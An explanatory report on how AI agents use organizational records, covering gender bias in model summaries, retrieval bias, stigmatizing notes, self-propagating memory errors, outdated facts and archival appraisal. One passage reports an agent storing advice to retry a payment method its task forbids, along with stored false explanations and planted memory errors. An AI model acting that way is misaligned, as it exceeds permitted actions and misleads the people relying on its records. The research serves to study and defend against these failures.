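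The test is whether a model treats the two versions alike. It does so if, for every possible summary y,

P(y | record about a woman) = P(y | same record about a man)

Two summaries rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared their tone, their topics and how often they used particular words.

If Rickman had compared summaries of real women's records with summaries of real men's, any difference might have arisen because the women had different needs or because social workers described similar needs differently. Swapping the gender in each record removes both explanations. If a social worker played down someone's pain, it is played down in both versions, so this bias cancels out when Rickman compares the two summaries. Any consistent difference that remains comes from the model's response to gender. Because the comparison cancels out biases already in the file, a model can pass this test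 and still repeat all of them.

The table shows how often two of the models used words related to three topics.

| Topic | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health words and 8 percent more mental health words for men than for women. All three of Gemma's gender differences were statistically significant, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures.

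The totals are modest, but the male and female versions of some summaries differed greatly. Gemma wrote that one man had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". In the female version, it called these "subsequent health complications". Gemma also used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men and found only 18 invented medical terms in the summaries from all four models. The differences arose mostly because Gemma left out the women's problems.

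The council allocates care according to need, so a vaguer summary could lead to less care. Rickman did not test this, but it is plausible because the 2018 experiment found that the wording of a note can change how doctors treat a patient.

Llama 3's result is unusual. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias found it. Llama 3's result also may not hold for other kinds of text. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in the model's summaries of Wikipedia material. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the method is more useful today than the scores. An organization can swap the genders in a sample of its own files and test whichever model it plans to use.

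### Bias in the collection and the retriever

When an agent searches a collection, the answer also depends on which documents the collection holds and which ones the retriever picks. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the bias of each part on one scale:

b = (share favouring group 1) − (share favouring group 2)

They asked questions that have good answers from either group, such as naming a famous athlete. A score of −1 means that every answer or document is about a man, and +1 means that every one is about a woman. They then modelled the bias of the whole system as

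R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the system's answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the model's bias when it has no documents. The sensitivity, s, measures how strongly the documents influence the answers, and ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents. Suppose L is −0.4, s is 0.8 and ε is zero. Balanced documents (E = 0) would leave R at −0.4, and the documents would need a bias of +0.5 to bring R to zero.

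Kim and colleagues assembled 176 documents about men and 176 about women and varied the proportions in the collection. With Llama 3.1 405B, the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the collection. They also trained retrievers to favour documents about women. Such a retriever could cancel the system's bias towards men with almost no loss of accuracy in ordinary searches, although it had only 109 million parameters, compared with the model's 405 billion. However, the relationship stopped being linear when they skewed the retriever heavily, and some models responded too little to the documents for any retriever to cancel their bias.

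Kim and colleagues passed only one document to the model, whereas most systems pass several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, weighted each document's bias by its position in the list and added up the results. The sum predicted the answers' bias when documents were arranged in new ways in 17 of 24 settings. Each document had less influence as the list grew longer. Reordering the documents to balance the predicted bias substantially reduced the actual bias in most settings.

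A deliberately skewed retriever makes sense only for questions where both groups offer equally good answers. Zhao and colleagues state that equal shares are not a general requirement. If a manager asks which suppliers broke safety rules last year, a retriever that balances the results between two groups of suppliers would hide evidence. A bias score of zero can be misleading, because a system that refuses every question gets zero without helping anyone.

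### Why retrieval raised bias in one study and lowered it in another

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used questions that the context doesn't answer. One mentions a boy and a girl who are new to a maths class and asks which of them performs poorly. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. The retriever added ten sentences from a collection that mixed stereotypes with reversed stereotypes, in proportions the researchers controlled.

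| Share of stereotyped sentences | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 10.0 | −2.4 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 |
| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 |

Bias rose at every step, even with a warning in the prompt that the sentences might contain stereotypes. The collection had much less influence when the question included enough information to answer it.

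*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found instead that retrieval reduced bias. In the main test, Llama 3 8B filled a blank in a sentence with either a stereotyped word or its opposite. Its overall bias score was 2.72 without retrieval, 2.33 with passages from Wikipedia and 2.31 with passages from general web pages.

Differences between the collections probably explain most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues took their sentences from datasets about stereotypes, while Parihar and Cheng used ordinary text that was probably less stereotyped than the model's own guesses. Both results make sense if documents pull a model towards their own leaning. Kim and colleagues' results on political questions support this idea. Their retrieved documents leaned liberal, with a score of −0.43, and all six models moved towards that score. Four models that scored between −0.81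 and −0.89 without the documents scored between −0.47 and −0.52 with them. Two Gemma models that started closer to neutral, at −0.14 and 0.00, moved slightly in the liberal direction. The results on gender questions showed no such pattern, so the idea does not always hold.

The measures differ as well. Parihar and Cheng's score for the fill-in test is

max{0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(opposite word)}

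If a model gives the stereotyped word a probability of 0.80 and its opposite 0.10, Parihar and Cheng's score is the natural log of their ratio, ln 8, or 2.08. If retrieval changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.15, the score falls to ln 4, or 1.39, but the model still prefers the stereotyped word. Zhang and colleagues' score counts answers, so it would not change. This difference in scoring can't fully explain the studies' different results, though, because Parihar and Cheng also found less bias on two benchmarks in which the model wrote freely. A second model, Mistral 7B, gave mixed results on the fill-in test.

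Neither collection resembles a company's performance reviews or complaint notes, so neither study shows how retrieving those records will affect a model's answers. To find out, the company has to compare the model's answers with and without its own documents.

The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. Parihar and Cheng found that asking the model to reason step by step raised the scores with retrieval to 3.41 and 3.53, while Huang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the effect of stigmatizing notes. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A fill-in sentence often gives the model no evidence for either word, so by reasoning it can only elaborate on associations. A medical note includes test results and a history that the model can reason from.

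### Rewriting or removing biased wording

One proposed remedy is to have a model rewrite the records in neutral language before the agent reads them. Huang and colleagues tried this by giving the model definitions of doubt, blame and disparagement and telling it to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than letting the model reason for longer about the original note. They conclude that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language, even though it influences the models' decisions.

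Another possible reason is that rewording can't restore information the original note left out. In the neutral obesity note, the patient "did not have time to attend" an exercise class, while in the stigmatizing version he "no-showed". A rewriter can change this to "did not attend", but can't recover the reason he missed the class. Part of the blame in the stigmatizing version comes from omitting that reason, so even a perfect rewrite would differ from the neutral note.

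Finding the notes that need rewriting is also difficult. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested small Llama models on 3,643 real hospital notes that experts had classified. The most accurate set-up caught 94.1 percent of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged 979 of the 1,860 acceptable ones, so 37 percent of its flags were wrong. About half of the test notes were stigmatizing. If only one in ten of a hospital's notes were stigmatizing, the same error rates would make 83 percent of the flags wrong. Larger models would probably do better, but a hospital should measure any model's error rates before letting it alter notes automatically.

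Rewriting can correct loaded verbs and remove irrelevant details. "Insists that his pain is still a 10" can become "reports 10/10 pain" without losing medical information. But a careless rewrite would turn "claims to have remained abstinent" into "has remained abstinent", which presents the patient's account as fact. "Reports that he has remained abstinent" removes the suspicion and still shows that the statement is his. The rewriting model may also add its own bias, as Gemma did when it summarized women's needs in vaguer terms.

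Overwriting the original note would destroy evidence. A patient who complains that staff dismissed their pain needs the note that says "insisting", and so does a hospital that wants to know which patients its staff doubt most often. The altered note would also no longer be an authentic record of what the clinician wrote that day.

Removing biased documents altogether loses even more information. Kim and colleagues warn that filtering a collection can leave the system with less knowledge. For example, the stigmatizing sickle cell note also contains the patient's oxygen level and his decision against exchange transfusions, which a doctor needs to know. Zhang and colleagues tried a milder method, in which another model summarized the retrieved sentences neutrally. This reduced the bias score from 14.5 to 6.4 for GPT-3.5 and from 24.0 to 18.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. But their sentences contained little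 except stereotypes, so there were few useful facts that a summary could omit.

It is safer to leave the original record unchanged and give the agent a neutral copy that links to it. For important decisions, the organization could run the agent on both versions and have a person read the original whenever the recommendations differ. This would double the cost of running the agent on those decisions, and none of these studies tested it as a safeguard. However, Huang and colleagues used the same comparison to measure the problem. If the original leaves out something important, such as the patient's reason for missing a class, staff can add a dated correction next to it.

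## Records that agents write and later read

The neutral copy of a medical note and the summary of a care file were both written by a model. Agents also close support tickets, take minutes and keep a memory, which *The Memory Trap* (2026) defines as information carried between sessions, such as past conversations or the agent's own notes. Once an organization stores such text where its search tool can find it, a later agent can retrieve it, rely on it and write another record from it. One agent's error can then appear in several documents that seem to confirm each other.

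### Copied text in medical records

Clinicians had a version of this problem before they used AI. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) reports that 50.1 percent of the 33 billion words in 104 million routine notes duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes and half from other people's.

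Duplicated text is not necessarily wrong, and Steinkamp and colleagues take its prevalence as a sign that copying helps staff cope with their documentation systems. But a doctor who finds the same allergy in twelve notes can't tell whether twelve colleagues asked the patient about it or one asked and eleven copied the answer. Software can find pasted text by looking for matching passages, but agents usually reword what they read, which makes their copies harder to find.

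### How errors enter an agent's notes

When an agent summarizes something in a note, it can easily leave out a condition. In an example from *The Memory Trap*, a user tells an agent to go ahead with one task without checking, and the agent records this as a standing rule, "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions".

A note can also connect two true statements without evidence for the connection. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tests automatic checks on memory records, and its instructions state that separate evidence for two claims does not support a connection between them. If a customer complained in March and cancelled in April, a note that the customer cancelled because of the complaint needs evidence that the complaint was the reason.

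Agents that write lessons from their failures can store a wrong explanation. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the task forbids. When the booking system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and retry the forbidden payment. *Honest Lying* (2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for false explanations that an agent stores and keeps acting on despite contrary evidence.

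*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. Distorting a stored value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97 percent of the resulting wrong answers quoted the distorted record. Checking the citations would not have caught those answers, because the cited record contained the wrong value.

### Three notes from one mistake

Suppose that on 2 March a heating engineer fits a new safety valve at Elm Court, phones the housing association, and mentions that Oak Court's valve is next. The agent that writes up calls confuses the two buildings. Other agents then write three more records without contacting the engineer.

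| Record | Text | What the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Call note, 2 March | "New safety valve fitted at Oak Court" | A transcript of the call |
| Repair ticket, 3 March | "Oak Court valve done, closing" | The call note |
| Monthly report, 31 March | "We replaced the safety valve at Oak Court" | The repair ticket |
| Reply to a tenant, 9 April | "Your building's valve is new this year" | The monthly report |

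In May a manager asks whether Oak Court still needs a valve, and the retriever returns the ticket, the report and the reply. They have different dates and wording and are stored in three systems, so each looks like a different department's own account. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents use evidence, would class all three as hearsay, meaning reports that passed through someone who did not establish the fact.

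The difference greatly affects how confident the agent should be. If notes like these are right nine times in ten, each independent note reporting a new valve multiplies the odds that the valve is new by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Those odds start at 1 to 1 if the manager thinks an old valve and a new one equally likely before reading any notes.

Three independent notes: 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or 1 chance in 730 of being wrong

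Three notes derived from one: 9 to 1, or 1 chance in 10 of being wrong

An agent that treats the notes as independent underestimates the risk 73-fold. Correcting the call note would not help the manager, because the other three records would remain.

Many real notes fall between these extremes. If the agent writing the monthly report had also seen an invoice for the valve, the report would add some evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each report is right 65 percent of the time.

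| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Value in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.0 |

They then told models to count each source only once, which is correct for pure copies. When the reports erred separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probability estimates became less accurate because they ignored useful evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the reports erred separately and helped when they were copies. The prompts also included how strongly the reports depended on each other, which an agent reading company files would seldom know. Telling agents to count each source only once in every case is therefore a poor substitute for recording which notes came from which.

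### Do models notice the shared origin?

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They varied the number and wording of the news reports that supported each claim. The table shows how many of the claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three rewordings, with a similar note |
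|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely disregarded the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note much better, but still accepted 36 percent of the claims when the reports differed in wording. The apparent variety of sources also mattered, as Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. Three company systems could give the same impression of variety as three newspapers. These are older models, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that stronger models can use information about origins if they are given it.

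Other studies disagree about how models treat repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repeats, while *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) finds that models prefer paraphrased repetition to distinct, independent evidence. Both findings could hold if models recognize a repeated sentence more easily than a repeated fact. Agents would then be likely to treat their own notes as additional evidence, because those notes are mostly paraphrases.

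Software that looks for matching text misses reworded copies. Metales and colleagues' duplicate detector found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three models had reworded. Recording where a note came from when the agent writes it is more reliable. The memory design in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) gives each record a pointer to its parent, and a paraphrase inherits the parent's source, so several records from the same source can count as one piece of evidence.

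### Errors that build up over time

An agent that saves its own work as examples for later tasks can get worse with experience. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples.

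| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce output much like the stored output, whether or not that output was right. The agent then saved the result, so any error it had copied could spread further. Saving everything clearly harmed performance in two of the three cases, and selecting carefully what to save helped in all three.

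The effect of deleting unhelpful examples also depended on the checker. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when the checker had the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 percent when the checker was a model. Few organizations have the right answers on file, so the results from checking against them are a best case.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, isolated the feedback loop between what an agent writes and what it later reads. Their agent started with ten records of one figure for an invented company, and in the main test nine of the ten had a wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records, answered a question about the figure and saved its answer to the store. No records were removed. In most runs, the store drifted towards being nearly all true or nearly all false. Only 3.6 percent of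 220 runs ended with between 31 and 51 percent of the records false.

A safeguard that admitted only new records agreeing with the majority made this worse. Because it kept out corrections, every model's store became more than 99 percent false. Adding verified records early worked better. Without any verified records, 47 percent of runs ended up mostly false, compared with 40 percent when they were added at the end and 20 percent when the same number were added at the start.

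These rates are not forecasts for company files, because the agent usually read randomly chosen records, and ranking records by similarity changed the results greatly in one setting. In a related finding, when every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the public facts they knew least well, compared with 41 percent for those they knew best. This finding does apply to private facts, since models don't learn them in training.

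Deleting a bad note may also come too late. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, and the log of those actions can lead a later agent to write the same rule again. Their design keeps the logs and outcomes, but the agent writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. In eight of nine comparisons on household, shopping and science tasks, this design outperformed three designs with more conventional memories. Keeping the logs resembles the archivist's preference for keeping the source, but the logs can still contain the mistake.

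### Retrievers and machine-written text

The retriever determines whether an agent's note or the human record behind it reaches the prompt. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on people's judgements of relevance favoured the machine-written version in every collection. The other eight gave mixed results.

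Further training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages marked as relevant, shifted three of those eight towards machine-written text in most collections. Huang, Bi and colleagues suggest that passages marked as relevant, like machine-written ones, tend to be more fluent, and that retrievers learn to use fluency as a shortcut for relevance. But their measure of fluency correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so fluency as they measured it can explain only a little of the preference.

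Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reached the same main conclusion on two collections. Training on MS MARCO shifted retrievers towards machine-written text, while retrievers without such training had no uniform preference. An organization therefore can't assume that its retriever has this bias, but it can test for it by checking whether agents' summaries of staff notes rank above the notes themselves. If the retriever is biased, an agent's tidy report about Oak Court may outrank the engineer's hurried but correct message.

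### Old and new versions in one memory

An agent that accurately saves every change will end up with several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for. On a test set of 468, ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions. Re-ranking the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5 percent, but the old version usually stayed next to it.

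Murshed then gave each method's top five results to two models, with and without the year of each statement.

| Method | Current version first | Old and current versions both in top five | Qwen2.5-14B correct, no years | GLM-4.6 correct, no years | Qwen2.5-14B correct, with years | GLM-4.6 correct, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
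| Similarity search, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match names, keep every version | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Match names, overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The two methods that match names returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, so the whole difference in accuracy between them came from the second to fifth results. When the statements had no years, Qwen was still 65.6 points more accurate with the method that overwrites, and GLM was 29.5 points more accurate. A model that reads "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" and "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" has no good reason to choose either if neither sentence has a date. It may rely on their order instead. For Qwen, re-ranking by date lowered accuracy by 22.9 points compared with ordinary search, but reversing the order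 produced a gain of 13.9 points.

Adding the year almost eliminated the problem. A company that tests only whether its retriever ranks the right record first would therefore miss both the failure and the easiest fix.

### Overwriting a fact or marking it invalid

Memory software can resolve a conflict between an old statement and a new one by overwriting the old one or by keeping it and marking it invalid. Overwriting leaves only one version to retrieve, but it destroys the history, so a mistaken replacement can't be undone. Marking lets someone undo a mistake and keeps the old version for questions about the past, such as those raised by an expense claim for a stay in January. However, it takes more storage and works only if the search takes the marks into account. In Murshed's test of 150 facts, the memory system Graphiti correctly invalidated most old statements, but its default search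 ignored the marks. The search put the current version first for 34.7 percent of questions, compared with 83.3 percent when Murshed ranked valid statements first.

Both repairs require the software to detect when two statements concern the same fact. Both versions remain active if it misses a match, and if it wrongly matches statements about different facts, a new hotel limit for London could replace the limit for Leeds.

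Matching a new statement to the older one it replaces is much harder when people shorten names, as they normally do. When every statement used full names, overwriting by exact match put the current version first for 97.2 percent of questions. This fell to 16.9 percent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. With these short forms, software that allowed partial matches reached 71.4 percent, and perfect recognition of matching facts reached 82.7 percent. Company records pose the same difficulty. The two hotel policies, for example, are worded differently.

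### Is the failure unavoidable in ordinary retrieval?

Yadav (2026) argues in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that serving outdated facts is an error ordinary RAG "cannot avoid by construction". Yadav developed MemStrata, a memory system that turns a statement into a subject, a relation and a value. For example, "The session timeout is 1800 seconds" becomes (session timeout, is, 1800 seconds). If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata marks the earlier one as superseded and stops retrieving it.

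In tests on four sets of 20 to 30 changing facts, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time when it had to answer, while MemStrata did so at most 3 percent of the time. As with contradictory policies, similarity did not reliably identify conflicting statements, because changing 1800 to 3600 alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

The results support the mechanism but don't justify the word "cannot". Yadav removed every date and other sign of age from the statements, so only their order of arrival showed which was current. Yadav then withheld that order from the RAG system, so it had to guess. Even in these tests, RAG did best on software versions, where a higher number suggests a newer version. In StaleBench, ordinary similarity search with years in the prompt led to correct answers about 96 percent of the time.

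Models can still give outdated answers when they are told which records are newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. On 74 questions, both models were always right when the current statement came with three unrelated ones. When an obsolete version of the current statement took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The test probably exaggerates how much outdated statements mislead models. Many of the "current" facts were invented and the obsolete ones true, as when Thomas Kyd replaced Pierre Beaumarchais as the writer of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have been relying on what they already knew.

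Ordinary retrieval can therefore avoid most of these errors if the dates are right and the model is good enough. MemStrata has the advantage that it never gives the model the old value. But while it recognized about 97 percent of replacements in template sentences, extraction fell to about 44 percent on messier text. It also treats whatever arrives later as newer, so if a colleague uploaded the 2022 travel policy after the 2026 one, it could treat £110 as the current limit.

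### Labelling what an agent wrote

Public archives have begun to issue rules for AI-written records. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells federal agencies to have a person review AI output. If an agency accepts the output as a final record without that review, it should say in the metadata that AI generated it. For an unreviewed meeting transcript, the title or notes field should show that AI generated it and that nobody has confirmed the content. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* asks the state's public offices to record that AI generated a document, which software they used, and the prompts, inputs or algorithms behind it.

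The label "AI-generated" alone would help a later agent little. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, marking where records came from made a difference only when the marks also indicated which records were true. If agents write most of a company's tickets, the label will appear on correct and incorrect tickets alike. The label "unconfirmed" is more useful, provided that staff check the content before removing the label.

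Neither label shows that several notes share an origin. The inputs matter most for tracing a shared origin, and the National Archives of Australia advises agencies to name the input sources in the metadata even when they can't keep the inputs themselves. In the Oak Court example, the ticket's metadata would list the call note as its source, the report's would list the ticket, and the reply's would list the report. An agent that followed those links would find that all three records came from a single phone call, and the call's transcript would show that the engineer had fitted the valve at Elm Court.

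## Appraisal: deciding which records an agent may use

An organization could remove the bad records that its agent keeps repeating. Archivists use the term "appraisal" for deciding which records to keep, for how long and why. They have argued for a century about who should do it and on what grounds, and much of that argument applies to a company that wants to clean up its files for an agent.

### Three approaches to choosing records

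In a 1922 manual, Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at Britain's Public Record Office, gave archivists no part in choosing which records to keep. Jenkinson valued records because offices make them to get work done, not to impress later readers, a quality the manual calls impartiality. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016) points out that an impartial record may still be inaccurate or its author dishonest. An archivist who keeps some records and destroys others introduces a personal judgement about what matters and breaks links between documents that help give them meaning. According to Tschan's *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (2002), Jenkinson also thought that nobody could predict what future researchers would want.

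The office that made the records could still destroy whatever it no longer needed. Under Jenkinson's "Golden Rule", it should keep enough for a successor to continue its work if the entire staff were lost in an accident. The rule suits AI agents, since an agent knows little beyond what is in the office's files. But leaving destruction to the office invites abuse. Cook, in *What is Past is Prologue*, objects that Jenkinson's approach would let presidents such as Richard Nixon destroy unfavourable evidence of their actions.

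Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, thought archivists had to select which records to keep. The Archives began in 1934 with a backlog of about a million metres of federal records, and by 1943 the government was producing another 600,000 metres a year. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) separates a record's primary value, its use to the office that made it, from its secondary value, its use to others later. Secondary value can be evidential, if the record shows how the office was organized and what it did, or informational, if it describes the people, things and events the office dealt with.

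The 2022 travel policy lost most of its primary value when the company replaced it. It still has evidential value because it shows what limit the company had set, and a little informational value as a clue to hotel prices in 2022. Some records have far more of one of these secondary values than the other. Schellenberg describes 65,000 cubic feet of government audit records that had very little evidential value but probably contained incidental information on a century of American history, so the National Archives asked outside specialists to help judge them.

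Terry Cook, who directed the appraisal of government records at the National Archives of Canada in the 1990s, wanted archivists to study an organization's work before its records. In macro-appraisal, which the institution introduced in 1991, an archivist ranks the organization's functions by importance, finds the office mainly responsible for each, and forms a hypothesis about where the best records are. The archivist then tests it on samples. *Appraisal Methodology* (Cook, 2001) gives the example of home insulation programmes for which four federal departments held files. Appraising each department separately would probably have left the archives with four sets of records instead of one. Cook also asked archivists to look for files that contradict the official account, so that researchers could weigh competing versions. The institution still draws on the method, according to Library and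 Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*.

For a company, macro-appraisal means starting with what the agent has to do. If staff will ask it about expenses, the company can identify the finance office as responsible for the hotel limit and have the agent rely on that office's policy instead of the wiki pages that repeat it. Tschan quotes Luciana Duranti's objection that this approach assumes "good provenance equals good content". The finance director's memo, for example, came from the responsible office but was still mistaken.

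### Retention schedules and clutter

A retention schedule turns appraisal decisions into rules by listing types of record, how long to keep each type and what to do with it afterwards. *AI Insights* (2025), a UK government guide for its records staff, recommends setting these rules for whole containers, such as an e-mail account or a team's site. At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, an official who wants a new SharePoint site fills in a form about its purpose and value. Software then creates the site and applies a retention label to everything staff put there.

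A record's retention period is how long the organization keeps it, which can differ from its validity interval, the time during which it applies. Suppose the company keeps each travel policy for seven years after replacing it. The 2022 policy stopped applying on 1 February 2026 but will stay on file until 2033, and an agent that treats every policy on file as current will quote the wrong limit until then. A retention period can also end while a record still applies. A fire-safety rule from 2009 that is still in force will disappear if someone saved it on a site with a ten-year retention label.

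Records managers call material that an organization has no reason to keep "redundant, obsolete and trivial", or ROT. Typical examples are duplicate files, papers from a long-closed project and messages about lunch. In the UK guide, ROT is part of the "digital heap", which is all the digital information an organization holds in its live and disused systems. Government bodies have been adding to their heaps for over two decades.

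Whether a document is ROT depends on its value to the organization, not its accuracy. A message about lunch is ROT even if it is correct. A company could therefore remove all of its ROT and still have many records that mislead an agent, such as board papers with wrong figures.

### The argument for a clean-up

The case for removing poor records before an agent uses them depends on three premises: the organization can identify its flawed records, removing them leaves the correct ones, and the organization loses nothing it needs. If all three hold, an agent that searches the remaining files should give reliable advice.

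Clean documents help. *RAGStress* (2026) reports that flaws in the documents' content overturned between 25 and 72 percent of the answers that models could get right from clean documents. But the researchers made the flaws themselves, so they knew which documents were bad.

An organization has to find the flaws in its records, and only some are easy to detect. Exact copies are the easiest, and even Jenkinson let archivists weed them out. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a collection of 1,526 passages, built from public sources to resemble a company's versioned documents, in which 143 passages were exact copies. However, removing duplicates of a false statement still leaves one copy, and exact matching misses reworded versions.

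Other flaws are harder to detect because the evidence is outside the record, as with the 2022 travel policy and the finance director's mistaken memo. Software that detects contradictions can show that two clauses conflict, but not which is wrong. Cleaning up the records also can't reveal the phone complaints that the housing association never logged.

Removing flawed records does not supply correct ones that are missing. In the Oak Court example, four documents wrongly place the new safety valve in that building. Deleting all four would remove the false statement, but it would not create a record that the engineer fitted the valve at Elm Court. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, call this limit a "retrieval ceiling". If the knowledge base has no authoritative document on a question, their agent can avoid making something up, but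 it can't give the right answer.

Even careful pruning of accurate documents can remove one that is needed later. *Zero-RAG* (2025) presents a method that makes searches more efficient by removing documents whose content the model already knows, yet it still allows for questions that need a removed document. If the document stating a private company's hotel limit is removed, the model has no knowledge of its own to replace it.

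The weakest premise is that the organization loses nothing it needs. Suppose an employee disputes an old claim and asks, "Which policy applied in March 2024?" The answer is the 2022 policy, with its limit of £110. If the clean-up deleted that policy, the agent will find only the 2026 one and may wrongly give its limit of £150.

An organization may also need to keep records that are wrong. If a manager relied on the finance director's memo to refuse claims for £150, an investigator needs the memo to find out why the manager refused them and who else received the wrong figure. Deleting the memo would protect future claimants but make it harder to repay the employees who had already lost money.

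Public archives show how badly people can misjudge which records others will need. In *Brief history of record management at the National Archives*, Rock recalls finding whole areas of British criminal justice history "blank and irretrievable". The papers of Royal Commissions survive, but the files that showed why governments set them up, and what happened afterwards, may not. An agent searching such an archive could report a commission's conclusions accurately but find nothing about the arguments that led to its creation.

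Keeping every record also causes problems. Storage and migration cost money, old files can contain personal data that the organization should no longer hold, and a larger collection contains more near-matches that a retriever could return. Schellenberg considered "a discriminating destruction" of some records a service to scholarship.

### Destroying, retaining and withdrawing

The word "removing" in the clean-up argument is ambiguous because an organization can choose between different ways of handling a record. Destroying a record means nobody can consult it again. Retaining it as evidence means keeping it intact, with its date, author and related files, for anyone who later needs to know what it said. Withdrawing it from an agent's search means the agent no longer finds it when answering ordinary questions, whether or not the organization keeps it.

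The table shows what each choice would mean for the 2022 travel policy.

| What the company does | "What is the limit today?" | "Which policy applied in March 2024?" | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retains it in ordinary search | £150, with some risk of £110 | The 2022 policy | Yes |
| Retains it but withdraws it from ordinary search | £150 | The 2022 policy, if the agent or a person can search withdrawn records | Yes |
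| Destroys it | £150 | No answer, or the wrong policy | No |

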